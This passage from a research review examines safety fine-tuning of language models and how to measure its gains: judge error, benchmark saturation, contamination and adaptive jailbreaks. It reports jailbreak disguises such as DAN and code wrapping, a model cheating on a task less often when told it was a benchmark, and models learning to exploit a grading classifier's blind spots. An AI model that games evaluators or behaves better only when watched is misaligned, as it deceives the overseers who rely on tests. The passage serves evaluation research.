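where $r$ is the safety score and $w$ is the weight on helpfulness. Setting $w$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO. With $w$ at 0.5, the loss initially pulls about seven times as hard towards a helpful answer that scores 2 points higher on safety than its rival as towards one that scores 2 points lower. Because $r$ is a score and not a yes-or-no label, MODPO can also take into account that one unsafe answer is worse than another.

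Zhou and colleagues trained models with different values of $w$ on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, so that a developer could choose the balance. They report that MODPO matched or beat reinforcement learning with several rewards, using about a third of the compute. Zhang and colleagues call MODPO highly inefficient because, they say, it needs separate RLHF for each goal. This seems mistaken, because MODPO trains the chat model without reinforcement learning, and a developer can reuse one safety reward model for every value of $w$.

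### Does the choice of loss matter?

In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) compared 11 losses on Falcon 11B, an open model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. They trained the instruction-tuned version on 47,077 answer pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, with the safer answer preferred. They then used Llama Guard 3 to classify its responses to about 14,000 harmful prompts from the ALERT test set and to 31,000 versions disguised with jailbreaks and other attacks.

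The table shows seven of the losses. "DPO" here means ordinary DPO on safety pairs, which Alami and colleagues call "Safe-DPO", but it is not Kim and colleagues' method. Robust DPO allows for some wrong preference labels, and KTO, NCA, SPPO and ORPO are other alternatives to DPO. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

| Loss | Harmless, ALERT (%) | Attack success rate, disguised prompts (%) | IFEval score (%) |
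|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 64.4 | 45.6 | 38.7 |
| ORPO | 66.4 | 33.1 | – |
| SPPO | 95.1 | 8.2 | 38.0 |
| NCA | 98.0 | 3.5 | 37.1 |
| KTO | 98.7 | 1.1 | 36.3 |
| DPO | 99.3 | 1.0 | 37.3 |
| Robust DPO | 99.9 | 0.1 | 38.7 |
| IPO | 99.9 | 0.1 | 27.4 |

Every loss except ORPO raised the harmless response rate above 95%, including the four not shown in the table. With this much safety data, the choice of loss affected the model's other abilities more than its safety. IPO had one of the best safety results but lost 11 points on IFEval, while robust DPO was equally safe and lost no points there.

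Alami and colleagues recommend NCA as the best balance, partly because most of the other losses hurt the model's mathematics. This is weak evidence because the model had very little mathematical ability to lose. The starting model scored only 1.2% on the mathematics test, and NCA scored 1.5%. Robust DPO looks like the better choice based on the figures in the table.

The true safety rates are probably lower than the near-perfect scores, because Llama Guard 3 missed almost half of the harmful answers in Liu and colleagues' tests. Alami and colleagues also did not test for over-refusal, and a model that had learned to refuse anything that sounded dangerous would do just as well on ALERT.

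## How is a gain in harmlessness measured?

Developers measure the gain from a final safety stage by testing the model before and after it. The result depends on the type of test, the prompts, the judge and chance.

### Recognising harm and producing it

Researchers use "harmlessness" for two abilities. One is recognising harm, which they test with multiple-choice questions, such as whether an action is morally acceptable. The other is not producing harm, which they test by sending the model harmful requests and judging its answers.

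Zhang and colleagues measured recognition with a combination of eight tests of bias, ethics and toxicity. They measured production by the rate of harmless responses on AdvBench, ALERT and Real Toxicity Prompts.

The two scores hardly vary together. Across six versions of Mistral-7B trained with different data and methods, the harmless response rate ranged from 39.71% to 96.91%, while the recognition score stayed between 56.42% and 59.09%. The version with the highest harmless response rate had the lowest recognition score. A model can evidently learn to refuse harmful requests without getting better at answering questions about ethics.

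A final safety stage is meant to change what the model produces, so the harmless response rate is the best measure of its effect. Averaging that rate with the recognition score understates the gain. In their summary, Zhang and colleagues report a 13% improvement for Zephyr, which is the average of a rise of about 26 points in harmless responses and no change in recognition.

### The main prompt sets

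AdvBench has 520 direct requests for harmful content. HarmBench has 400, sorted into categories so that testers can see where a model fails. ALERT has about 15,000 ordinary harmful prompts and 31,000 disguised ones. StrongREJECT includes a judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 and is designed to avoid counting "empty" jailbreaks, in which the model complies but gives no real help. WildJailbreak has a test set separate from its training data. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes this test set as 2,000 disguised harmful prompts and 210 disguised harmless ones.

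A test is saturated when almost every model does almost perfectly on it, so the scores no longer differ enough to compare models. Tests that use direct requests are nearly saturated for models with ordinary safety training. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) compared three models with only 1.7 billion parameters. All three had attack success rates near zero on two sets of direct requests, and only stronger attacks revealed differences between them. In a smaller experiment with an artificial medical dataset, five versions of a model all refused direct requests, but one stronger attack almost never succeeded against one version and succeeded 43% of the time against another.

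AdvBench is probably saturated for the same models, since it also consists of direct requests. But saturation depends on the model as well as the prompts. Zephyr was far from perfect on Zhang and colleagues' test, and by the strict standard in *ARES*, the released Qwen3-1.7B failed on about a third of HarmBench prompts. Disguised prompts, like those in WildJailbreak, leave more room for improvement. A developer should choose at least one prompt set on which the starting model often fails.

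### Three kinds of judge

The judge can be a search for stock refusal phrases, which counts any answer without one as harmful. It can also be a safety classifier or a general language model with a written rubric, such as the 0-to-5 scale in *ARES*.

The table shows how each might judge four invented answers to a request for help breaking into a neighbour's house.

| Answer | Refusal phrases | Safety classifier | Rubric score |
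|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | Safe | Safe | 0 |
| Explains that burglary is a crime and suggests asking the neighbour for a key | Harmful | Safe | 0 or 1 |
| "I'm sorry you're having trouble", followed by working instructions | Safe | Harmful | 3 or more |
| Agrees to help but gives useless advice | Harmful | Either | 1 |

The phrase search gives an attack success rate of 50%, but it flags a harmless answer and misses the worst one. The classifier gives 25% or 50%. The rubric gives 25% if only scores of 3 or more count as harmful, and up to 75% if any score above 0 does. A developer could therefore report a large or small improvement from the same answers.

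Li, Tang and colleagues report both a phrase search and a model judge's verdicts, which together show how many answers neither refused nor gave harmful help. For models that write out their reasoning, the tester must also decide whether to judge the reasoning. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) count a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer is harmful. Saglam and Kalogerias generated only 128 tokens per answer, so their test would miss any harm that came later.

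Model judges often repeat the same kind of mistake. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, people labelled 500 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had wrongly flagged 43 answers as harmful and missed three harmful ones, so it overstated the rate of harmful answers in that sample by 8 percentage points. All 43 false alarms were refusals followed by harmless material, such as an explanation of the danger. Other judges undercount harmful answers, as GPT-4o-mini did when Kumar and colleagues compared its verdicts with people's.

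### Is a judge no better than a coin toss?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* audited four judges using 100 HarmBench requests, five attacks and four open models. People rated 6,642 of the models' answers from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. On a balanced sample of harmful and harmless answers, many of the judges' accuracy figures were close to 50%. The HarmBench classifier, which graded Zephyr, was right only 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to undisguised requests.

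These figures make judges look worse than they would on an ordinary test. People rated only answers that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that are easy to judge. But a flag alone is still weak evidence of harm. By the audit's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful, or about 22%. The percentages printed beside those counts are reversed, but the counts fit the ratings, where low scores were the most common.

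False alarms distort results most when a study samples many answers to each request and counts the attack as successful if the judge flags any of them. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, independently each time. If a model refuses the same request 20 times, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. In one comparison from the audit, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged answers to a request before concluding that an attack worked.

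### Correcting the rate for judge error

If a developer knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, a simple formula can correct the result. As before, $h$ is the true share of harmful answers, $r$ is the judge's recall, and $f$ is the share of safe answers that it flags. The observed rate $p$ is then

$$p = hr + (1-h)f$$

Solving for $h$ gives

$$h = \frac{p-f}{r-f}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula in terms of sensitivity ($r$) and specificity ($1-f$). The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the researchers who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

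Suppose a judge flags 12% of a model's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate is

$$h = \frac{0.12-0.05}{0.90-0.05} \approx 8.2\%$$

Out of 1,000 answers, about 82 are harmful, and the judge flags 74 of them. It also flags 46 of the 918 safe answers, for a total of 120. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the observed rate by the judge's precision. Here that gives 7.4%, because the correction removes the false alarms but does not add back the eight harmful answers the judge missed.

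The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. If the developer estimated the specificity from 100 human-checked safe answers, the true value could plausibly be between 0.91 and 0.99, which would put the corrected rate between 3.7% and 12.4%. Checking more answers by hand might therefore help more than adding test prompts.

A very safe model is especially hard to measure this way. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 would flag 5% of the answers from a model that never gave a harmful one. If the judge flagged only 3%, the formula would give an impossible rate of −2.4%. That could happen by chance, or because the judge makes fewer false alarms on this model's answers than the developer assumed.

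A judge that misses most harm creates the opposite problem, making a model look safer than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of fault in a transaction-handling system, and concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge is uninformative. That slightly overstates the case. If a judge catches 20% of harmful answers, never raises a false alarm and flags none of 100 answers, the true rate of harmful answers is probably below about 15%, which rules out a very dangerous model but is weak evidence that the model is safe.

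### The judge may treat the two models differently

A before-and-after test compares two models, and the judge may make different mistakes on each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can reverse a ranking. Two judges marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions with known correct answers. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw scores put it about 12 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates increased that gap to 22 or 33 points, depending on the judge. Both judges were much less reliable on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's.

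Safety training could easily cause a similar problem, because it changes how a model writes. Suppose it cuts the true harmful rate from 30% to 8%, but also teaches the model to explain its refusals, and the judge sometimes misclassifies these explanations as harmful. The judge's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 15%, while its sensitivity stays at 0.90. The observed rate falls from 30.5% to 21%. Correcting the second figure with the old error rates gives 18.8%, so the improvement appears to be only about half its real size. If the new model instead began its harmful answers with a sentence of refusal, and the judge missed more of them, the improvement would look too large.

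The remedy is to have people check a separate sample of answers from each model. Fiedler had the best results with a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels:

$$\hat{h} = h_{\text{checked}} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{checked}})$$

Here $h_{\text{checked}}$ is the harmful rate that people found in the checked sample, and $p_{\text{checked}}$ and $p_{\text{all}}$ are the judge's rates on that sample and on the full test. The number $\lambda$ is close to zero for a poor judge, so the estimate then depends almost entirely on the rate people found. Even this method overstated Gemma's lead in biology, putting it at 13 to 15 points, though it picked the right model. Fiedler concludes that when a judge is this unreliable, researchers should make weaker claims instead of looking for a more favourable formula.

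### How much could be chance?

Even with a perfect judge, a test uses only a sample of the harmful requests that people might make. If a model gives harmful answers to 5% of 520 prompts, or 26 of them, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times0.95}{520}} \approx 0.019$$

or about 1.9 percentage points either way. The true rate for similar prompts could therefore be anywhere from about 3.1% to 6.9%. With the 2,000 harmful prompts in WildJailbreak's test set, the margin would be about one point. If the model passes all 520 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

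Suppose that training reduces the number of successful attacks on those 520 prompts from 36 to 26, or from about 7% to 5%. The strength of this evidence depends on how many individual prompts changed. If the model now passes ten prompts that it used to fail and fails no new ones, a change this lopsided would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. If it passes 25 that it used to fail but fails 15 new ones, the probability is about 15%. Researchers should therefore report changes in both directions, not just the two totals.

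The margin of error also leaves out variation in training. *The Great Pretender* (2026) cites Fraser and colleagues, who found that randomness and trivial changes in procedure caused surprisingly large differences in safety scores after fine-tuning. They recommend several runs despite the cost. Li, Zhen and colleagues had the same guard judge each response nine times and took the majority verdict. This reduces randomness in the judging but cannot correct a mistake that the guard makes every time.

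### One classifier for training and testing

Zhang and colleagues used the same classifier to label the training answers for Zephyr and to grade the trained model. This is risky because training can teach a model to exploit the classifier's blind spots.

Suppose a classifier never flags a harmful answer that begins with a warning. Before training, 40 out of 100 test answers are harmful and four of those begin with a warning, so the classifier flags 36. The training data label answers with warnings as safe, and the model learns to add warnings. After training, 20 answers are harmful, but 15 of those begin with a warning, so the classifier flags five. The measured harmful rate has fallen by 86%, although the true rate has only halved.

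Saglam and Kalogerias's experiment is a more extreme case. Their method adjusts the numbers that represent a prompt, without retraining the model, until OpenAI's moderation tool gives the answer a low harm score. They use the same tool to grade the result, and report that the method removes nearly every flagged answer. The answers may well be safer, but the result mainly shows that the method can lower the tool's harm scores.

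A second judge that was not used in training would be a better test. Bai and colleagues similarly checked their chat models with a reward model they had kept out of training. A second judge would not be enough on its own, because judges share blind spots. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. People should therefore also check some answers, including ones that neither judge flagged.

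### Test prompts that resemble the training prompts

A model may do well on a test because the training data included the same requests. Suppose a quarter of the test prompts are close copies of ones in the training data, and before training the model fails on 40% of both the copies and the other prompts. After training, it fails on none of the copies and 30% of the others. The overall failure rate falls from 40% to 22.5%, but the rate on new requests falls by only ten points.

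Paraphrases of training prompts are harder to find and remove from a test set than exact copies, and they are likely because so many collections cover the same familiar crimes. Li, Tang and colleagues say that models reliably refuse direct requests because the safety training data contain similar examples. Zhang and colleagues took their training prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and their test prompts from other collections, which is good practice but does not rule out paraphrases. A developer can check for paraphrases by comparing each test prompt with the training prompts closest to it in meaning, and report the results with and without the close matches.

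Some overlap in subject between the training and test prompts is desirable, since the aim is to make the model refuse that kind of request. It becomes a problem when a researcher presents the result as evidence about requests the model has not seen.

### Attackers who adapt

A low attack success rate on a fixed set of prompts is weak evidence that the model would resist a determined attacker, who can try something else after a refusal.

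Li, Zhen and colleagues measured how much the result depends on the attack used. They tested 32 open models on about 22,000 prompts from five collections, including AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. One kind of additional attack raised attack success rates by at most about 5 percentage points, while another raised them by about 35 to 41. Under the strongest attack, the rate for Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct rose from 0.6% to 96.5%, so a test without that attack would have made the model look almost perfectly safe.

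The attack requires access that only some online services allow, though anyone who downloads an open model has it. The researchers did not tailor their attacks to each model, so someone who did might succeed more often. Their overall ranking uses the worst result from several attacks, which comes closer than an average to measuring what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

Testers can also measure how long it takes to break a model, which can show improvement that a pass-or-fail result would miss. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government says that every system the institute tested remained vulnerable, but that the time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

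After a final safety stage, a developer should at least search the trained model for new failures, using methods other than those that produced the training prompts.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave better because it suspects that it is being tested. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found evidence in 43% of audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

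A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it sometimes cheated. Adding a sentence that said the task was part of a benchmark cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used only one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

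Cheating on a task is also different from answering a harmful request, and a small model from 2023 such as Zephyr is probably much less able to recognise a test. Newer models, though, can presumably easily recognise a list of blunt requests for bombs and poisons as a test. Developers could add prompts that look like ordinary conversations and check whether telling the model that it is being tested changes the result.

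### A checklist for before-and-after tests

1. Give both models the same prompts, with the same settings and maximum answer length.
2. Report the harmless response rate separately from multiple-choice scores.
3. Include prompts on which the starting model often fails, and remove close matches to the training data.
4. Use at least one judge that had no part in the training.
5. Have people label a sample of flagged and unflagged answers from each model, without knowing which model wrote them.
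6. Report raw and corrected rates with margins of error, and count the prompts that changed in each direction.
7. Repeat the training several times, if the budget allows.
8. Search for new failures in the trained model.
9. Test harmless requests as well, to detect over-refusal.

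## What did 1,500 prompts do to Zephyr-7B-beta?

A ten-minute final safety stage cut Zephyr's rate of harmful answers from about 37% to 11%, averaged over four sets of test prompts. Zhang and colleagues reported this in their BFPO paper, a spotlight at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025. The drop is too large to dismiss, but the experiment supports some of their other claims less well.

### From 9,000 prompts to ten minutes of training

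The training data were the roughly 1,500 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts left after failure filtering, with safety labels from the HarmBench classifier and helpfulness rankings from PairRM. Zephyr had failed on only 17% of the original 9,000 prompts, even with two chances to fail on each. That is surprisingly few for a model that gave harmful answers to 80% of AdvBench requests. The training prompts must have been much easier for Zephyr than some of the test prompts, so Zephyr had to learn something from this stage that carried over to harder requests.

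Training took about 10 minutes on four A100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, that costs about $1.33. Generating and labelling the 18,000 answers would add to this.

The training was also very light. The public model card for *dpo-selective-redteaming* on Hugging Face describes a Zephyr run of this kind, with one pass through the data and 32 pairs per update. The card doesn't identify which of the paper's runs it describes, but with those settings, 1,500 pairs would give about 47 updates.

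### The results

Zhang and colleagues trained four copies of Zephyr on the same prompts, one each with DPO, IPO, BFPO and multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL). MORL rewards a model for a weighted combination of scores, which here came from ArmoRM.

In the table, helpfulness is the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares the tested model's answers to ordinary requests with those of a stronger model. Recognition is the average of 12 scores on questions about bias, ethics and toxicity. The composite is the average of recognition and the harmless response rate. All figures are percentages.

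| Training | Helpfulness | Recognition | Harmless response rate | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Zephyr) | 10.99 | 59.05 | 62.94 | 60.99 |
| MORL | 12.56 | 58.57 | 65.02 | 61.80 |
| IPO | 13.74 | 59.32 | 72.82 | 66.07 |
| DPO | 13.07 | 59.28 | 74.39 | 66.83 |
| BFPO | 14.41 | 59.02 | 88.79 | 73.90 |

The helpfulness figures come from the full results in the paper's appendix. The main text gives 13.07 for DPO, IPO and MORL, which looks like a copying error. BFPO ranks first in both, but its lead over IPO is only 0.67 points.

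### Taking the 13% apart

The 13% improvement that Zhang and colleagues report is the rise in the composite, which averages a 25.85-point gain in harmless responses and a 0.03-point fall in recognition. One of the 12 recognition scores, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model favours a stereotyped sentence over a less stereotyped one. A high score is therefore bad, but the average seems to treat it as good. This hardly affects the result because Zephyr's CrowS-Pairs score only moved from 62.02 to 61.72.

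The harmless response rate is itself an average of four tests, and Zephyr improved on them very unevenly.

| Training | Real Toxicity Prompts | AdvBench | ALERT, ordinary | ALERT, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Zephyr) | 85.82 | 20.19 | 79.08 | 66.68 |
| MORL | 87.66 | 21.15 | 82.13 | 69.16 |
| IPO | 87.91 | 41.35 | 87.48 | 74.55 |
| DPO | 87.99 | 44.00 | 89.22 | 76.33 |
| BFPO | 87.82 | 86.54 | 86.34 | 94.47 |

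On AdvBench, the number of harmless answers rose from 105 to 450 out of 520. This accounts for almost two-thirds of the rise in the average, although AdvBench has far fewer prompts than ALERT. If every prompt in the two benchmarks counted equally, Zephyr's average would still rise from about 70% to 92%.

DPO and IPO both did better than BFPO on ordinary ALERT prompts. The test has about 15,000 of these prompts, so DPO's lead of 2.9 points is too large to come from the choice of prompts. On Real Toxicity Prompts, which asks a model to continue a piece of text, all four methods scored within half a point of one another.

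BFPO also left Zephyr safer on ALERT's disguised prompts than on the ordinary ones, even though the disguises are meant to make prompts harder to refuse. Zephyr may have learned to refuse anything strangely worded, or the classifier may miss more harm in answers to disguised prompts. Testing the model on harmless prompts with the same disguises would help show which explanation is right.

### Why did BFPO beat DPO?

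One possible explanation is that DPO is poorly suited to teaching refusals. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, based on an analysis of how the DPO loss changes a model. But it can't be the whole explanation, because when Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO on safety data alone, its harmless response rate was 96.91%, though its helpfulness fell to 4.34%.

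The pairs may matter more than the loss. DPO and IPO finished within two points of each other. This makes sense for such a short run, because the two losses push a model in much the same way until it has moved far from its starting point. BFPO pushes harder than either on pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer and, unlike them, favours the less helpful answer when both are unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues say that for DPO and IPO they treated the safer answer as the preferred one. That rule is clear when only one answer is safe, but the classifier cannot rank two unsafe answers by safety. If the researchers used PairRM's ranking for those pairs, they trained the DPO and IPO models to give the more useful of two harmful answers, and part of BFPO's lead comes from putting those models at a disadvantage.

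How much this matters depends on how many of the 1,500 pairs had two unsafe answers, which the paper doesn't report. The filtering figures are consistent with almost any number. If every prompt had the same chance of drawing a harmful answer, about 9%, only around 70 pairs would have two. If Zephyr always failed on some prompts and never on the rest, all 1,500 would. The real number is somewhere in between, and anyone could count the pairs in the data file linked from Hugging Face's *BFPO redteaming Zephyr 7b beta* page.

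A fairer test would give DPO the same preferred answer as BFPO in every pair, or remove the pairs with two unsafe answers from both methods' training data.

### Why did reinforcement learning barely help?

MORL raised the harmless response rate by only two points, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to ArmoRM's closely spaced scores. They conclude that making a model safer by reinforcement learning requires a lot of data specific to that model, high-quality labels, and a reward model trained on those data.

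Close scores are a problem only in relation to $\tau$, the penalty for drifting from the reference model. In the ideal model, a score gap of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds of the better answer by

$$e^{\Delta r/\tau}$$

If ArmoRM scores a refusal 0.05 higher than a harmful answer, the odds of the refusal rise by a factor of 1.6 with $\tau$ at 0.1 and by a factor of 148 with $\tau$ at 0.01. Zhang and colleagues report using 0.01 for all the baselines, so even ArmoRM's small gaps should have been enough to change Zephyr a lot if training had run to completion.

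Their explanation could still be right for a short run. If the errors in ArmoRM's scores are as large as the gaps between good and bad answers, Zephyr needs many samples to learn which answers are better. Multiplying the scores by a constant would not help, because it would enlarge the errors too. A second reward model would have been a useful check, but the paper reports results with only one.

Reinforcement learning against a public reward model can work better than this. In the *ARES* experiments, training against the unrepaired reward model raised the share of safe answers on HarmBench from 75% to 86%. The comparison is loose because Liang and colleagues used a different chat model and twice as many prompts, but it is evidence against the idea that public reward models are generally too weak for safety fine-tuning.

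Something is also wrong with the MORL figures. Zhang and colleagues separately trained Mistral-7B with MORL on a general mixture of helpfulness and safety data. It scored 21.15, 82.13 and 69.16 on AdvBench and the two parts of ALERT, exactly the same as the Zephyr copy. Two different models would almost never match to two decimal places on three tests, so either somebody copied the figures or the researchers tested the same model twice. They say that MORL gained more from the red-teaming prompts than from general data, but the harmless response rates were 65.02% and 64.88% respectively, and the whole difference comes from Real Toxicity Prompts. I would put little weight on either MORL result.

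### Did Zephyr become more helpful?

Zephyr's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.99% to 14.41% with BFPO. It would be surprising if training only on harmful prompts made a model better at ordinary requests. The data contained no pairs of safe answers, so BFPO could not teach Zephyr which of two safe answers was more helpful.

A more likely explanation is that the two figures measure different things. AlpacaEval's original win rate favours long answers. The length-controlled version, as *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been the same length. Zhang and colleagues say they report the length-controlled rate, which dates from April 2024. But *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary* (2023), a survey first posted the previous November, already gives Zephyr's score as 10.99, so the starting figure seems to be the original win rate. The figures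 after training are presumably length-controlled.

The other results fit this explanation. All four trained copies scored higher than Zephyr, including the MORL copy, which hardly changed on anything else. If MORL's 12.56% is close to Zephyr's true length-controlled score, BFPO's gain is less than two points. AlpacaEval has 805 requests, so each score has a margin of error of a little over two points, and a gain that small could easily be chance.

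The experiment is better evidence that BFPO did not make Zephyr much less helpful on ordinary requests. Someone could easily settle the question by scoring the original Zephyr and the trained copy with the same version of the test.

### How close did it come to full training?

Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with BFPO on 60,000 examples. That run, including supervised fine-tuning, took about 12 hours on the same four chips, or 72 times as long as the final safety stage.

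The next table compares both models with three public chat models that they tested. Beaver is a model from the team behind PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Model | Helpfulness | Recognition | Harmless response rate | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr with BFPO, 1,500 prompts | 14.41 | 59.02 | 88.79 | 73.90 |
| Mistral with BFPO, 60,000 examples | 13.33 | 59.09 | 95.24 | 77.16 |
| Beaver 7B | 1.00 | 52.38 | 91.23 | 71.80 |
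| Llama 2 chat 7B | 7.60 | 51.38 | 96.21 | 73.80 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.90 | 60.68 | 94.79 | 77.74 |

The short stage achieved 80% of the full run's gain in harmless responses over Zephyr's starting point, with one-fortieth of the examples. That is impressive, although the short stage also relied on all the alignment training that Zephyr's developers had already done.

The remaining 20% makes a large difference. On AdvBench, Zephyr still gave 70 harmful answers after the short stage, while the fully trained model gave seven. On ordinary ALERT prompts, Zephyr's harmful rate was 13.7%, compared with 1.4% for the fully trained model. The short stage might be enough for a developer who only wants a safer model than the original Zephyr, but a model that helps with one in seven direct harmful requests is still not very safe.

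Zhang and colleagues say that the short stage performs comparably with methods that need expensive red teaming. The trained Zephyr scores slightly higher than Llama 2 and Beaver on the composite, but only because those two models scored lower on the recognition questions. Both gave fewer harmful answers than Zephyr did. Zephyr's real advantage is that it is more helpful, and this would probably still be true if its AlpacaEval score were corrected by a few points.

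Llama 3 did better than the trained Zephyr on all four measures. Unless a developer has a particular reason to keep an old model, switching to a newer one may work better than any final safety stage.

### What the experiment did not test

All these results come from one 2023 model with an unusual amount of room to improve, and the paper reports only one run of each method. I doubt chance explains BFPO's 26-point gain, or all of its 14-point lead over DPO, but the gap of less than two points between DPO and IPO could easily reverse in another run.

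Using the HarmBench classifier for both labelling and grading may have inflated the gain, but the AdvBench result is probably too large for that to explain most of it. Zhang and colleagues have released the trained model, so another team could have people or a different classifier judge its answers.

Over-refusal is a more serious gap. Every training prompt had drawn a harmful answer, and neither this training nor the later tests included harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous. AlpacaEval might barely detect over-refusal, because few of its requests sound dangerous.

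## Does it work on models that already had safety training, and how much data does it take?

An extra round of training can make a model much safer even when its developer has already taught it to refuse harmful requests. The best evidence comes from Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, who cut the success rate of jailbreaks against four such models by 11 to 31 percentage points. For three of the four, about 2,000 examples produced most of the gain. But the two Llama models improved much more than the two Qwen models, and one Llama model also started refusing many harmless requests.

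### Four aligned models and 61,830 prompts

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues built the Egida dataset from nine public collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench. They reviewed 2,949 harmful requests and sorted them by hand into 27 topics. They disguised the requests in 20 ways, such as putting them in the past tense, adding distracting tasks or wrapping them in Python code. The original and disguised requests together made 61,830 prompts.

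Training and testing shared no topics or disguises, so a model that had only memorised the training attacks would do no better on the test. Training used six broad topics, such as violent crime and cybercrime, and 11 disguises. The test used three other topics (illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crimes, and health) and nine other disguises, including DAN, a well-known prompt that tells the model to act as an AI without rules.

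Each model answered the training prompts, and its unsafe answers became the rejected answers in its own preference pairs. The preferred answers were safe ones from Mistral 7B and Microsoft's Phi-3 Small, which received the undisguised requests and were told to answer as safely as possible. When both gave safe answers, the researchers used Mistral's, because Phi's were mostly one-line refusals. This produced between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs per model, which the researchers used to train that model with standard DPO.

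The team published exact figures with the trained models, for example in HPAI-BSC's *Qwen2.5 72B Instruct Egida DPO* and *Qwen2.5 7B Instruct Egida DPO*. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on Egida's test prompts and on ALERT prompts with the same disguises.

| Model | Egida, before | Egida, after | ALERT, before | ALERT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7 | 3.8 | 44.6 | 3.8 |
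| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.4 | 0.9 | 32.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.1 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 41.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 23.5 | 12.5 | 32.9 | 21.0 |

The judge, Llama Guard 3, matched the researchers' own labels only about 78% of the time, so the difference between 0.9% and 3.8% is too small to read much into. The gap between the Llama and Qwen families is far too large for the judge's errors to matter. After 1,000 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was already safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen.

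The researchers could not find the cause. Both developers had pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens and used DPO for alignment. Training settings don't explain it either, because models of similar size were trained with the same ones. The most effective attacks also varied between models, even within a family. A developer who reads about a good result on Llama should therefore test the method on their own model before relying on it.

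Comparisons between model sizes are harder to interpret. The large models used a learning rate ten times as high and batches eight times as large as the small models, so size may not be the only reason they behaved differently.

### What the $3 and $20 pay for

The largest training runs took 1.59 hours on a single H100 chip for the small models and 10.23 hours for the large ones, or about $3 and $20 at cloud prices. These runs used all of each model's pairs, so training on only 2,000 would cost less.

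HPAI-BSC lists 64 chips beside the 10.23 hours, but almost certainly not every chip ran for that long, because all 270 training runs in the project took only 45 hours in total. Running all 64 chips for 10.23 hours would have used about 655 chip-hours and cost about $1,300.

The $3 and $20 figures leave out the computing needed to generate the answers and test the models. Across the whole project, safety testing took 1,029 hours of running time and used about twice as much energy as training. A developer planning a similar project should probably budget more for testing than for training.

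### Why 2,000 pairs may need far more prompts

More data made all four models safer. For three of them, most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 pairs, while Qwen 7B improved steadily as the data increased.

Those were pairs from prompts on which the model had failed, so a developer has to try more prompts than that. If the model fails on a share $q$ of prompts and answers each one once, collecting $N$ failures takes about

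$$\frac{N}{q}$$

prompts. At the 27.4% failure rate that Llama 70B had on the Egida test before training, 2,000 failures would take about 7,300 prompts. At its rate after training, 0.9%, they would take about 220,000. A second round is therefore much harder to supply than the first, unless the developer finds better attacks.

Other recent studies also find that a small amount of data can have a large effect. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) studies models that send each token through only some of their parts. In most settings, a quarter to a half of the jailbreak examples worked about as well as all of them. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) varies the amount of data for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. It concludes that the quality of the examples mattered more than their number, and that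 successful jailbreaks taught the model more than plain harmful requests did.

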